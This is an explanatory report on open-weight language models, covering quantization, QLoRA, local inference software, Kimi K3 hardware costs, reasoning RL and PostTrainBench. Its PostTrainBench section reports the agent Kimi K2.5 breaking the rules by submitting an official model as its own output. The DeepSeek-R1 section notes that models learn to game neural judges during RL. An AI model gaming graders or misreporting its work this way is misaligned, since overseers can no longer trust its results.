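
At 8 bits, the loss is usually too small to measure. At 4 bits, it depends on the method, the model and the task. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, tested two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 on six sets of mathematics, science, coding and logic problems. They also measured how much longer the compressed models reasoned before answering:

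| Precision and method | Qwen3-4B: average score | Qwen3-4B: extra reasoning | Qwen3-30B: average score | Qwen3-30B: extra reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 72.5 | | 74.8 | |
| 4 bits, simple rounding | 61.2 | 42.5% | 75.6 | 43.0% |
| 4 bits, GPTQ | 71.6 | 12.0% | 74.6 | 3.7% |
| 4 bits, AWQ | 73.2 | 8.2% | 74.1 | 14.4% |
| 3 bits, GPTQ | 67.1 | 48.7% | 74.7 | 19.0% |
| 3 bits, AWQ | 45.7 | 276.1% | 68.4 | 32.8% |

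Each set had at most 100 questions, so differences of a point or two mean little. The larger model clearly tolerated compression better. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) likewise found that a model with 14 billion weights lost only 4% of its accuracy on average at 3 bits with AWQ. No method is best for every model. AWQ did well on the small Qwen3 at 4 bits, but *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) found that it cut the scores of Google's Gemma 3 by around 20%.

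The extra reasoning can cancel the gain in speed. A 4-bit model generates each token faster because the chip has less data to read. But on one set of logic problems, Lian and colleagues found that the original small model took 285 seconds and a 4-bit version took 292, because the 4-bit version generated more tokens.

Standard methods do badly at about 2 bits, especially on small models. The reasoning tends to loop until it reaches the length limit. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) found this effect mild in a model with 32 billion weights and much stronger in one with 8 billion. Further training can recover some of the loss. *Right On Q* (2026) trained 2-bit models on their own reasoning and beat the best standard method by more than 10 points on two small models.

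The label "2-bit" can also mislead. In a small trial of 40 hard mathematics problems, *Beyond 4 bits* (2026) scored a 4-bit model at 65% and a 2-bit one at 50%. But the 2-bit model came with large lookup tables for restoring its weights, which brought its true size to 7.23 bits per weight, making it bigger than the 4-bit model.

Quantization can cause agents, which take many steps and use tools, to make more errors along the way without much change in their final scores. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran open models as customer-service agents at 16, 8 and 4 bits. At 4 bits, Gemma 4's success rate on telephone-support tasks fell only from 66.7% to 65.4%, but the share of its tool calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The test allowed ten failed calls per task, which gave the agent time to recover. When the team counted only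 successes with at most two failed calls, the gap between the versions was 16.7 points instead of 1.3.

Only two of ten combinations of model and task showed a significant rise in errors at 4 bits, and none did at 8. The compressed models made almost no new kinds of mistake, and models that rarely called missing tools at 16 bits mostly stayed reliable. A simple change to the scaffold, prompting the agent to read each error message and try again, removed the damage from compression. Compression may do more harm on other tasks. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites earlier work in which 4-bit agents lost 1% to 3% on tool use but 10% to 15% on realistic applications.

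### QLoRA and fine-tuning on one card

Fine-tuning takes far more memory than running a model. Ordinary training stores a correction for every weight, plus running averages that set the size of the next adjustment. For the largest LLaMA, this comes to about 12 bytes per weight, or 780 gigabytes. LoRA avoids most of the extra memory by training only a small add-on, but it still has to keep the original weights in memory, and these take up 130 gigabytes.

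In May 2023, Tim Dettmers and colleagues at the University of Washington combined LoRA with quantization in a method called QLoRA. It stores the original weights at 4 bits and never changes them. It restores one layer at a time to 16 bits for the calculation, then discards the restored copy. Training traces the errors back through these fixed weights but adjusts only LoRA's add-on weights, which stay at 16 bits. QLoRA makes the 4-bit weights more accurate by packing the 16 allowed values more closely near zero, where most weights lie. It also quantizes the scales, which saves about 3 gigabytes on a 65-billion-parameter model.

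This was enough to fine-tune the 65-billion-weight LLaMA on one 48-gigabyte card in 24 hours. The resulting chatbot, Guanaco, reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on a set of 80 questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. That figure has the same weakness as the early ratings of Vicuna, since such judges reward style. More convincingly, 4-bit fine-tuning matched 16-bit fine-tuning on standard tests with right answers. The method let a university group or a hobbyist adapt a model that would otherwise have needed a server full of data-centre chips, but they still needed LLaMA's weights.

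### From llama.cpp to vLLM

Few users needed to understand these methods, because volunteers and small companies built them into free software. One program, llama.cpp, came out a week after the LLaMA leak and needed no Nvidia card. It could compress the weights to 4 bits each, which shrank the smallest LLaMA to about 4 gigabytes. Within days, one user was running that model on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, at about ten seconds per token.

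The early files often stopped working when the software changed. In August 2023, the project introduced GGUF, a format that puts the weights, the vocabulary and the model's settings in one file and leaves room for later additions. A GGUF file can also store different parts of a model at different precisions, using more bits where rounding does the most harm. Volunteers began to publish GGUF versions of popular models soon after each release, usually in several sizes, so most people could download a compressed model instead of compressing one themselves. Miqu also spread as GGUF files.

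Ollama and LM Studio, both from 2023, made llama.cpp easier to use. Ollama downloads and starts a model with one typed command, while LM Studio is a desktop program with a search box and a chat window.

Servers answer many people at once, and each conversation needs its own working memory. Older systems reserved enough for the longest possible answer, and researchers at Berkeley found that this wasted 60% to 80% of that memory. Their program vLLM, released in June 2023, allocates memory in small pages as each conversation grows, much as an operating system does, and wastes under 4%. The same chips can then serve several times as many users.

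These programs removed much of the need for expertise, though more for hobbyists than for businesses. In a survey of 1,411 developers for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 27% named computing costs as a challenge with open models, the most common answer. Security and compliance followed at 26%, while 23% named the complexity of deployment and 18% the difficulty of fine-tuning. Developers also put open models into production less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to tooling rather than the models' abilities.

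### Kimi K3 and the limit of compression

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At 4 bits, the rule gives 1.4 terabytes. According to Spheron, a company that rents out chips, the download is 1.56 terabytes because some parts stay at higher precision. Moonshot trained K3 to work at 4 bits, so users can't shrink it fourfold as they did LLaMA. Compressing it further means going to 3 or 2 bits.

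Just holding the file in memory would take 49 RTX 5090 cards. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), a set of instructions for running the model, lists two servers of H200 chips as a working setup. With eight chips each, the two servers have about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total, roughly the same as one server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips. According to the hosting company Northflank, the 64 or more accelerators that Moonshot recommends are for serving many users, and Moonshot has published no minimum.

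At $2 per chip-hour, running 16 chips all year would cost about $280,000, and running 64 would cost $1.1 million. A company with tens of millions of dollars for AI can afford either. A university group could rent 16 chips for a day, at $768, to run an experiment. Running 64 chips all year would use up the annual budget of an actor at the bottom of the mid-resourced range.

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, a design that reduces the computation for each token but not the memory the model needs. Many of its layers contain a large number of blocks called experts, and a small network called a router picks a few of them for each token. Featherless, which hosts open models, estimates that K3 reads about 52 gigabytes of weights per token. At 4 bits, that is 104 billion weights, or under 4% of the total, so K3 does about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with 104 billion weights.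 But the router may pick different experts for the next token, so all of them have to be ready.

Reading fewer weights for each token makes slower memory more practical. Featherless calculates that a server with ordinary memory, which can deliver 576 gigabytes a second, could produce at most 11 tokens a second from K3. If K3 used all its weights for each token, the limit would be about one token every two and a half seconds. Even 11 tokens a second is too slow for an agent, though it may be fast enough for jobs left to run overnight. At the extreme, *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) describes experimental software that runs a 1.5-terabyte model slowly with 25 gigabytes of memory.

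Moonshot itself didn't have enough hardware to meet demand for K3 and stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling it, Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reported. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own chips and sell access. Customers of these hosts need no hardware, but they are again sending text to somebody else's server. Unlike users of a closed model, they can move to another host if one raises its prices or cuts them off.

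### How long frontier performance takes to reach a gaming card

Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models that fit on one gaming graphics card matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The average lag was 6.3 months on a combined index of tests and 12.4 months on users' preferences. The true lag may be longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests and the estimate assumes a short context.

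Open models of any size are closer to the frontier than those limited to one card. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts their average lag at around three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives a lag of 93 days for 3 December 2026, measured from when a closed model first reached the score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's successor to K3. The two estimates from 2025 used different measures, but comparing them suggests that being limited to one card added roughly three to nine months.

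More recent evidence on single cards is inconsistent. In September 2026, Mozilla put the best model that runs on one server 10 points below the leader on a combined index, and the best that runs on one chip 23 points below. A month earlier, the investor Tunguz had reported that Qwen3.8-27B, which runs on his laptop, scored a point above GLM-5.2, an open model with 753 billion weights. If small models can match much larger ones, the lag for home users may have shortened since 2025. But index scores are weak evidence of how well a small model handles long or unfamiliar work.

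### When hardware is the binding constraint

The release of K3 changed almost nothing for someone with one gaming card. The weights were free, but compressing them enough to fit on the card would degrade the model too much. More memory would let this person run better models that already exist, so this person's limit is hardware. The same is true of an organisation that has to keep its data in-house and can't afford a server.

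Better weights still help people whose hardware stays the same. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracked the best model that would run on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory. The top score on a combined index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. Part of the gain came from compression, since the 2026 model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fitted only as a GGUF file with much of it stored at 2 bits. But the laptop's owner could not have trained either model, so the improvement also depended on developers continuing to release strong models small enough to fit.

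A company that can pay for 16 data-centre chips, by contrast, can already run the best open model. Buying more chips would let it serve more people but wouldn't make that model more capable. Unless it can use the extra chips to train something better, the capability it can offer is limited by the weights it can get.

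## 2025: teaching open models to reason and the dependence of the gains on the base model

When OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it published neither the weights nor the training method. Four months later, DeepSeek published both for a model with similar scores. Researchers spent much of 2025 trying DeepSeek's method, and cheaper versions of it, on open models of different sizes and families, and found that the same training greatly improved some models but did little for others.

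### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning with a simple scoring rule. The model attempts mathematics problems with known answers and programming problems with tests, and a program rewards it for a correct result and for laying out its reasoning in the required format. Nobody has to write worked solutions or grade the reasoning. The team avoided using a second neural network to judge these problems because, during long training, a model tends to find ways to score well with such a judge without solving the problem.

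For each question, the model writes 16 answers. If rᵢ is the reward for answer i, the training calculates

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

and makes the tokens in an answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose four answers are right and earn 1, while twelve are wrong and earn 0 (leaving out the reward for format). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all earn the same and the model learns nothing from the question.

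The method therefore needs a model that already solves some of the problems. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has about a 15% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. For a model that solves it once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.16%, so training would have to repeat the problem about 600 times, on average, with 16 attempts each time, to produce one correct answer to learn from.

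### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek first applied this training to its own base model, which has 671 billion weights and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model wrote about 5.3 million answers during training. Its score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard problems from an American high-school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, though nobody had given it examples of this.

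The answers from that model, R1-Zero, mixed English with Chinese and were hard to read. DeepSeek made a more usable model, R1, by starting with a few thousand readable examples and alternating fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, compared with 79.2% for o1. DeepSeek's earlier chatbot, V3, which had the same base model but more conventional post-training, scored 39.2%, so the new post-training added about 40 points. The gain in knowledge was much smaller. R1 scored 30.1% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, compared with 24.9% for V3.

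DeepSeek had earlier tried the same method on two smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion weights, and it failed. As their answers got longer, the models began to repeat themselves, and their AIME scores did not meaningfully improve. The team saw large gains only after moving to models with 32 billion weights or more, and recommended that others start with large models too.

But factors other than size also mattered. DeepSeek later applied the method to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model specialised in mathematics, and reached 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own post-trained version. Pretraining data probably also helped R1. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their large base model had seen a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models. They say this helped it produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to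 select from.

### Six distilled models

DeepSeek also released six smaller models, which it made by distillation. It used R1 to generate 800,000 training examples, then fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on them, with no reinforcement learning. The table gives their scores on AIME and on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science:

| Base model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
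| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0% | 65.2% |

OpenAI's GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, scored 9.3% on AIME and 49.9% on GPQA. The smallest distilled model easily beat GPT-4o at competition mathematics but remained far behind in science, which requires more knowledge. All six distilled models learned from the same examples, so the 44-point range in their AIME scores comes mainly from differences among the models DeepSeek started with.

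To compare techniques on one base model, DeepSeek also trained the 32-billion-weight Qwen directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. That version scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled version, and did worse on the science and coding tests. Direct training also took far more computing power.

Distillation was the better way to get a good reasoning model of this size, but it depended on R1 and therefore on DeepSeek's much larger base model. Guo and colleagues thought that going beyond human intelligence might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

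### s1 and TinyZero

Other groups soon got much of the improvement with far less data. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had a Google reasoning model, Gemini Flash Thinking, write out solutions. They kept 1,000 questions that were well presented, difficult and varied, and fine-tuned the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 on them and their solutions. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, which would cost about $14 at $2 per chip-hour.

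On AIME 2024, the model's score rose from 8 of the 30 problems to 15. It rose to 17 when the program made the model reason for longer by blocking the marker that ends its reasoning and adding the word "Wait". For example, when asked how many times the letter r appears in "raspberry", the model first counted two, then reread the question after the added word and found three.

The $14 excludes most of what the project relied on. Alibaba had pretrained the model and taught it to follow instructions, and Google had built the teacher model, which scored 60.0% on AIME compared with the student's 56.7%. The team's skill in choosing the 1,000 training examples also mattered. Choosing them at random, or only for length or variety, lowered the AIME score by around 30% on average, while training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial gain.

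Only 53.6% of the 1,000 chosen solutions were correct, and so small and flawed a set seems unlikely to have taught the model that much mathematics. *Continually self-improving AI* concludes from this experiment that the ability to reason was already latent in the pretrained weights.

TinyZero, by a group at Berkeley, reproduced R1-Zero on a small scale without a teacher model. It used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Its developers put the cost at under $30.

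### The same training on Qwen and Llama

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) used TinyZero's code to train two base models with 3 billion weights each, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, on Countdown. In this game, the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32 might answer (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models were poor at this at first. After 250 steps of identical training, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

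The team looked for four habits in the models' reasoning: checking results, abandoning a failing approach, setting smaller goals and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what appears in successful answers, so it had less to strengthen in Llama. A larger Llama with 70 billion weights showed more of these habits, but still rarely abandoned a failing approach.

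Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned the small Llama on Countdown examples, written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that showed the habits. After this priming, Llama matched or outperformed Qwen when trained with the same reinforcement learning. Examples with the right habits but wrong answers worked just as well, while examples padded with meaningless tokens left Llama at 30% to 35%. So the habits mattered more than correct solutions or longer answers. Llama also matched Qwen's improvement after the team continued its pretraining on mathematical web pages selected and adapted to show more of these habits.

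A team that knew only the reinforcement learning recipe would have concluded that it needed a different base model, when it could have kept Llama by using priming. Know-how therefore made up for a weakness in the base model at little cost. But the priming examples came from a much stronger model, and the test was one simple game. Priming also would not supply knowledge that a base model lacks.

### Gains from random rewards

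Some gains from reinforcement learning may not come from the reward. In 2025 Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba mathematics model, with rewards assigned at random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo 2 models and sometimes made them worse.

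One explanation is that the training strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. The algorithm limits how far a single update can change the probability of each token, and this limit may favour tokens that were already likely. Qwen's mathematics model often reasons by writing computer code, which helps it on these problems. Training that makes it write code more often therefore raises its score, even when the rewards carry no information.

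Another possible explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1. Training with random rewards might then only make Qwen better at recalling answers. On a newer set of problems that Qwen could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), Alibaba's own technical report also acknowledges possible contamination from the MATH dataset.

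Neither explanation is complete, since other researchers have found gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training a version of OLMo 2 with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also told the model to solve a mathematics problem. This instruction seems to draw out useful behaviour, some of which the random updates then reinforce.

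Much of the evidence for cheap reasoning training comes from Qwen models on older tests, whose questions may have been in Qwen's pretraining data, so some of the reported gains are probably too high. The s1 team removed test questions from its own examples but could not remove any from Qwen's pretraining data. Contamination is less likely to explain the main results. In DeepSeek's tests, R1 solved 75% of the problems on the 2025 AIME, which took place after R1 was trained. Contamination is also an unlikely reason for Qwen's lead in Countdown, because both models started out equally weak.

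### Whether reinforcement learning adds new ability

If reinforcement learning only strengthens what a model can already do, the base model sets a limit on it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

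1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Imagine a test with ten problems. A base model has a 10% chance of solving each one per attempt. After training, it always solves six of them and never solves the other four:

| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 65% | 99.5% |
| After training | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The trained model is six times as good on the first attempt, but the original can solve more of the problems given enough attempts.

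Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They tested Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, coding and visual problems against versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the originals solved more with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts at each.

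Some of the base models' correct answers could have been lucky guesses, since a mathematics answer can be right even when the reasoning is wrong. To check, the team read the reasoning for the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had solved 25 of these, and had produced at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them. The coding results are also evidence against lucky guessing, because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

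Models distilled from a stronger teacher, by contrast, solved problems that their base models did not solve even with many attempts. This fits DeepSeek's result at 32 billion weights and suggests that a smaller actor can get past the limits of its base model by distilling a better one.

But a high pass@128 is often of little practical use, because someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell which of the 128 attempts is right unless a program can check them. If a model used to find the right answer once in fifty attempts and finds it on the first attempt after reinforcement learning, it has become far more useful, whether or not the ability is new.

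Other researchers have disputed the finding itself. In ProRL, published in May 2025, a team at Nvidia trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on a wider mix of tasks, including logic puzzles. They reported that it learned to solve some problems that the starting model failed to solve, however many attempts it was given. The gains were largest on tasks where the starting model had been weakest. The starting model was the smallest of DeepSeek's six distilled models, so it had already learned from R1.

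*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can take a model beyond what its base model can do, if the training problems follow a curriculum. A curriculum usually starts with easier problems. Practice on these could help the model solve a harder problem often enough to learn from it, even if it initially succeeded only once in 10,000 attempts.

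The replies show that the limit Yue and colleagues found does not apply to all reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues tested open models from early 2025 after fairly short training, and suggested that longer training and tasks with many steps might achieve more. Still, a developer with little computing power will probably get results closer to theirs than a developer who can train for months.

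### PostTrainBench

People wrote all of these recipes. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do this work. Each agent got a base model with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, one H100 chip, internet access and ten hours to raise the model's score on a particular test. The agents had to find their own data and write their own training code.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to make Gemma 3, a small Google model, better at writing Python functions. Claude first trained it on about 203,000 examples, but the job timed out. With four hours left, Claude cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing file and got a working model, then trained again on 30,000 examples. Gemma's score rose from 0% to 37.3%. The run cost $4.62 in API charges, plus up to about $30 for chip time.

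The table shows the average results for the four base models in the first version of the study, from March 2026, where Claude Opus 4.6 was the best agent. The official versions are those that the models' developers had post-trained:

| Test | Base model | Base model with solved examples in the prompt | After training by Opus 4.6 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
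| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| Science (GPQA) | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| Calling software functions (BFCL) | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

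The agent tripled the average score, but a prompt with solved examples did nearly as well. The agent's entire advantage over the prompt came from function calling, which requires the model to produce a command in an exact format. On the other six tests combined, ten hours of training improved scores no more than the prompt did. Base models often fail these tests because they present their answers badly, which is relatively easy to fix.

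On narrow tasks, agents sometimes beat the model's developers. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma 3 to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's official version. Google had trained its version to do many things well, while the agent trained for a single test. The result is also somewhat uncertain because this agent often trained on the test questions by mistake, as the public dataset labels them as training data. The study used an AI judge to detect such runs and gave them the base model's score, but the judge could have missed some.

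### Newer scores

Agents have improved since. In the version of *PostTrainBench* for ICML, a machine learning conference held in mid-2026, the best agent reached 27.9%, still well short of the official 51.1%. Other teams have raised scores by giving agents better tools. *AutoTrainess* (2026) provides written procedures for planning, preparing data, training and evaluation, which an agent would otherwise have to organise itself with only its built-in tools and a command line.

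*ANDES* (2026) reports a larger jump with a tool that diagnoses a model's weaknesses and generates training data to address them. GLM-4.7, an open-weight Chinese model, scored 7.5% with an ordinary scaffold, no better than the untrained base models. With the tool it scored 33.4%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 28.6%. Rank and colleagues had expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers. They thought approaching 50% would probably take distillation, reinforcement learning or new methods.

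Even these scores are from the first half of 2026, and developers have released stronger models since. Some researchers are also training models specifically to do post-training. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that generates many post-training tasks for agents to practise on, so that the skill becomes part of the model's weights.

### What know-how is worth when an agent can supply it

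An organisation with a base model and no machine learning staff can now get a basic fine-tune for tens of dollars. That lowers the value of routine know-how, such as how to find a dataset, write a training script and fix errors. The agents relied heavily on this know-how. All of them used fine-tuning on examples as their main method, and only Anthropic's models tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage.

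Expert knowledge has kept more of its value. The official versions of the small models scored far higher because skilled teams had spent thousands of chip-hours and many rounds of testing on them. GLM-4.7's jump with a better tool also shows that know-how still mattered in 2026. But once someone publishes such a tool, others can copy it at almost no cost.

The agent is itself a strong model, so getting know-how from it also requires access to a strong model. If the only capable agents were closed models, their providers could refuse to help customers train their own models. GLM-4.7's result suggests that open-weight models can do the work too. A developer that publishes a strong model may therefore give smaller actors both a model to enhance and much of the skill needed to enhance it.

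If everyone can use the same agents, knowing how to fine-tune will give nobody much of an advantage, and differences between base models will matter more. One agent in the study, Kimi K2.5, broke the rules by submitting Alibaba's official version of a small Qwen model after its own attempts to train the model had produced only garbage.

Computing power may also matter more. Lambert (2026) argues in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly becoming too resource-intensive for most groups, much as pretraining had become by early 2023.

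## 2025 and 2026: whether growing reinforcement learning makes enhancement expensive

Lambert argues that most groups can no longer afford full post-training. If so, reinforcement learning is the main reason. In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that post-training a model took about 0.2% as many chip-hours as pretraining it. A year later it put the share for a newer model at over 10%, and by then xAI, the company that makes Grok, had announced reinforcement learning on the scale of pretraining. An enhancement that costs as much as the original model is not cheap, so it matters whether everyone now has to spend that much or only frontier companies do.

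### Where the money goes

An RL run repeats four steps many times. The model writes answers to a batch of problems, a program runs any tools or tests the answers call for, a grader scores each answer, and the training algorithm updates the weights.

Writing the answers is often the slowest step, even though producing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per weight and training on it takes six. A model can train on a whole answer at once but has to write it one token at a time, which leaves much of the chip idle. Some answers are also much longer than others, so chips that finish early may have to wait. *Thomson* (2026), which describes the training of two language models, reports hardware utilisation of about 85% for continued pretraining but only about 35% and 56% for two stages of RL, with wide variation in both.

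Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, reduced this waiting by using some chips only to generate answers and others only to update the weights. The chips that generate answers switch to the new weights as soon as those are ready, even halfway through an answer. This method reached about the same final performance as the more common one, with less computation.

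The cost of grading depends on the task. A program can check a number almost for free, but checking code means running it, and judging an essay takes a person or another model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes using fixed rules to score reasoning and agent tasks, and a judge model with separate criteria for each prompt to score everything else. The *Thomson* team set aside 32 of Nvidia's B200 chips for its judge model throughout each RL stage, which would cost $1,536 a day at $2 per chip-hour.

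Someone also has to prepare the tests. DeepSeek trained R1 on 7,655 problems from two programming competition websites, which don't publish the tests they use to mark entries. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the team had an older model write candidate tests, then kept only those that correct past entries passed and incorrect ones failed.

### What a small run and a large run cost

*Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports training an agent with 8 billion weights for about 72 hours on four H200 chips. That is 288 chip-hours, or $576 at $2 each. For R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained by RL alone, DeepSeek used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours. That is 101,376 chip-hours, or about $203,000. Two runs from *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which trained models to write code, fall in between:

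| Run | Weights | Chips | Hours | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 8 billion | 4 | 72 | 288 | $576 |
| Coding model | 7 billion | 32 | 19 | 608 | $1,216 |
| Larger coding model | 32 billion | 256 | 44 | 11,264 | $22,528 |
| R1-Zero | 671 billion | 512 | 198 | 101,376 | $202,752 |

These are rough figures, because the chips differ in speed and newer ones usually rent for more than $2.

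The best-known price for reasoning training is DeepSeek's $294,000. Only $82,000 of that was for R1 itself, while $202,000 went on R1-Zero and $10,000 on creating training data. The total excludes the base model, which cost about $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. It also excludes the team's preparatory experiments with a smaller model on older chips.

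Before DeepSeek published its $294,000 figure, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* cited an estimate of about $1 million for R1's RL, or 20% of the cost of pretraining. The published total is only about 5.5% of the pretraining cost. Outside estimates for companies that publish less could be just as far off.

### The growth of RL since 2024

Developers have disclosed the size of their RL in different ways:

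| Date | Model | What its developer disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | Post-training took 5,000 chip-hours, 0.2% of the 2.66 million for pretraining |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning training took 147,000 chip-hours, about 5.5% of V3's pretraining (published in September) |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | About ten times as much training compute as o1 |
| July 2025 | xAI's Grok 4 | Over ten times as much compute as before |
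| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Post-training budget above 10% of the cost of pretraining |
| October 2026 | A reasoning model for Indian languages | RL took 763 chip-hours, 1.4% of the recorded total |

The first figure understates the work behind V3. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 learned some of its reasoning from models in the R1 series, and the 5,000 chip-hours don't appear to include training those models. For V3.2, DeepSeek gave a share but no chip-hours. If it measured the share against V3's pretraining, the budget was more than 266,000 chip-hours, or about $530,000. DeepSeek thought open models had fallen behind closed ones on hard tasks partly because their developers spent too little on post-training. V3.2 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released four months earlier.

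OpenAI and xAI disclosed ratios instead of amounts. When it launched o3, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had increased training compute by "an additional order of magnitude". Epoch AI thinks this almost certainly means RL compute alone. In OpenAI's chart, an early version of o1 with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute scores about 25% on a hard mathematics test, which would be unlikely if the chart included pretraining.

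xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) reports RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 chips, but not how long the run lasted or how many of the chips it used. xAI also wrote that better software and algorithms had made its training six times as efficient.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had predicted this growth in January 2025. In an essay that Epoch AI quotes, he wrote that raising RL spending from $100,000 to $1 million was still enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise it to hundreds of millions and then billions.

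Some smaller developers still use little reinforcement learning (RL). *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 35,000 chip-hours for three stages of continued pretraining and 17,205 for fine-tuning on examples. At $2 per chip-hour, the RL run cost about $1,500. These figures exclude tests, failed runs and discarded experiments, so the whole project cost more.

### Diminishing returns

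Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, used more than 400,000 chip-hours to find out what extra RL buys. At $2 each that would cost $800,000, and the team used GB200s, which usually rent for more. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems and tested it on similar problems it had not seen. The results fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)ᴮ)

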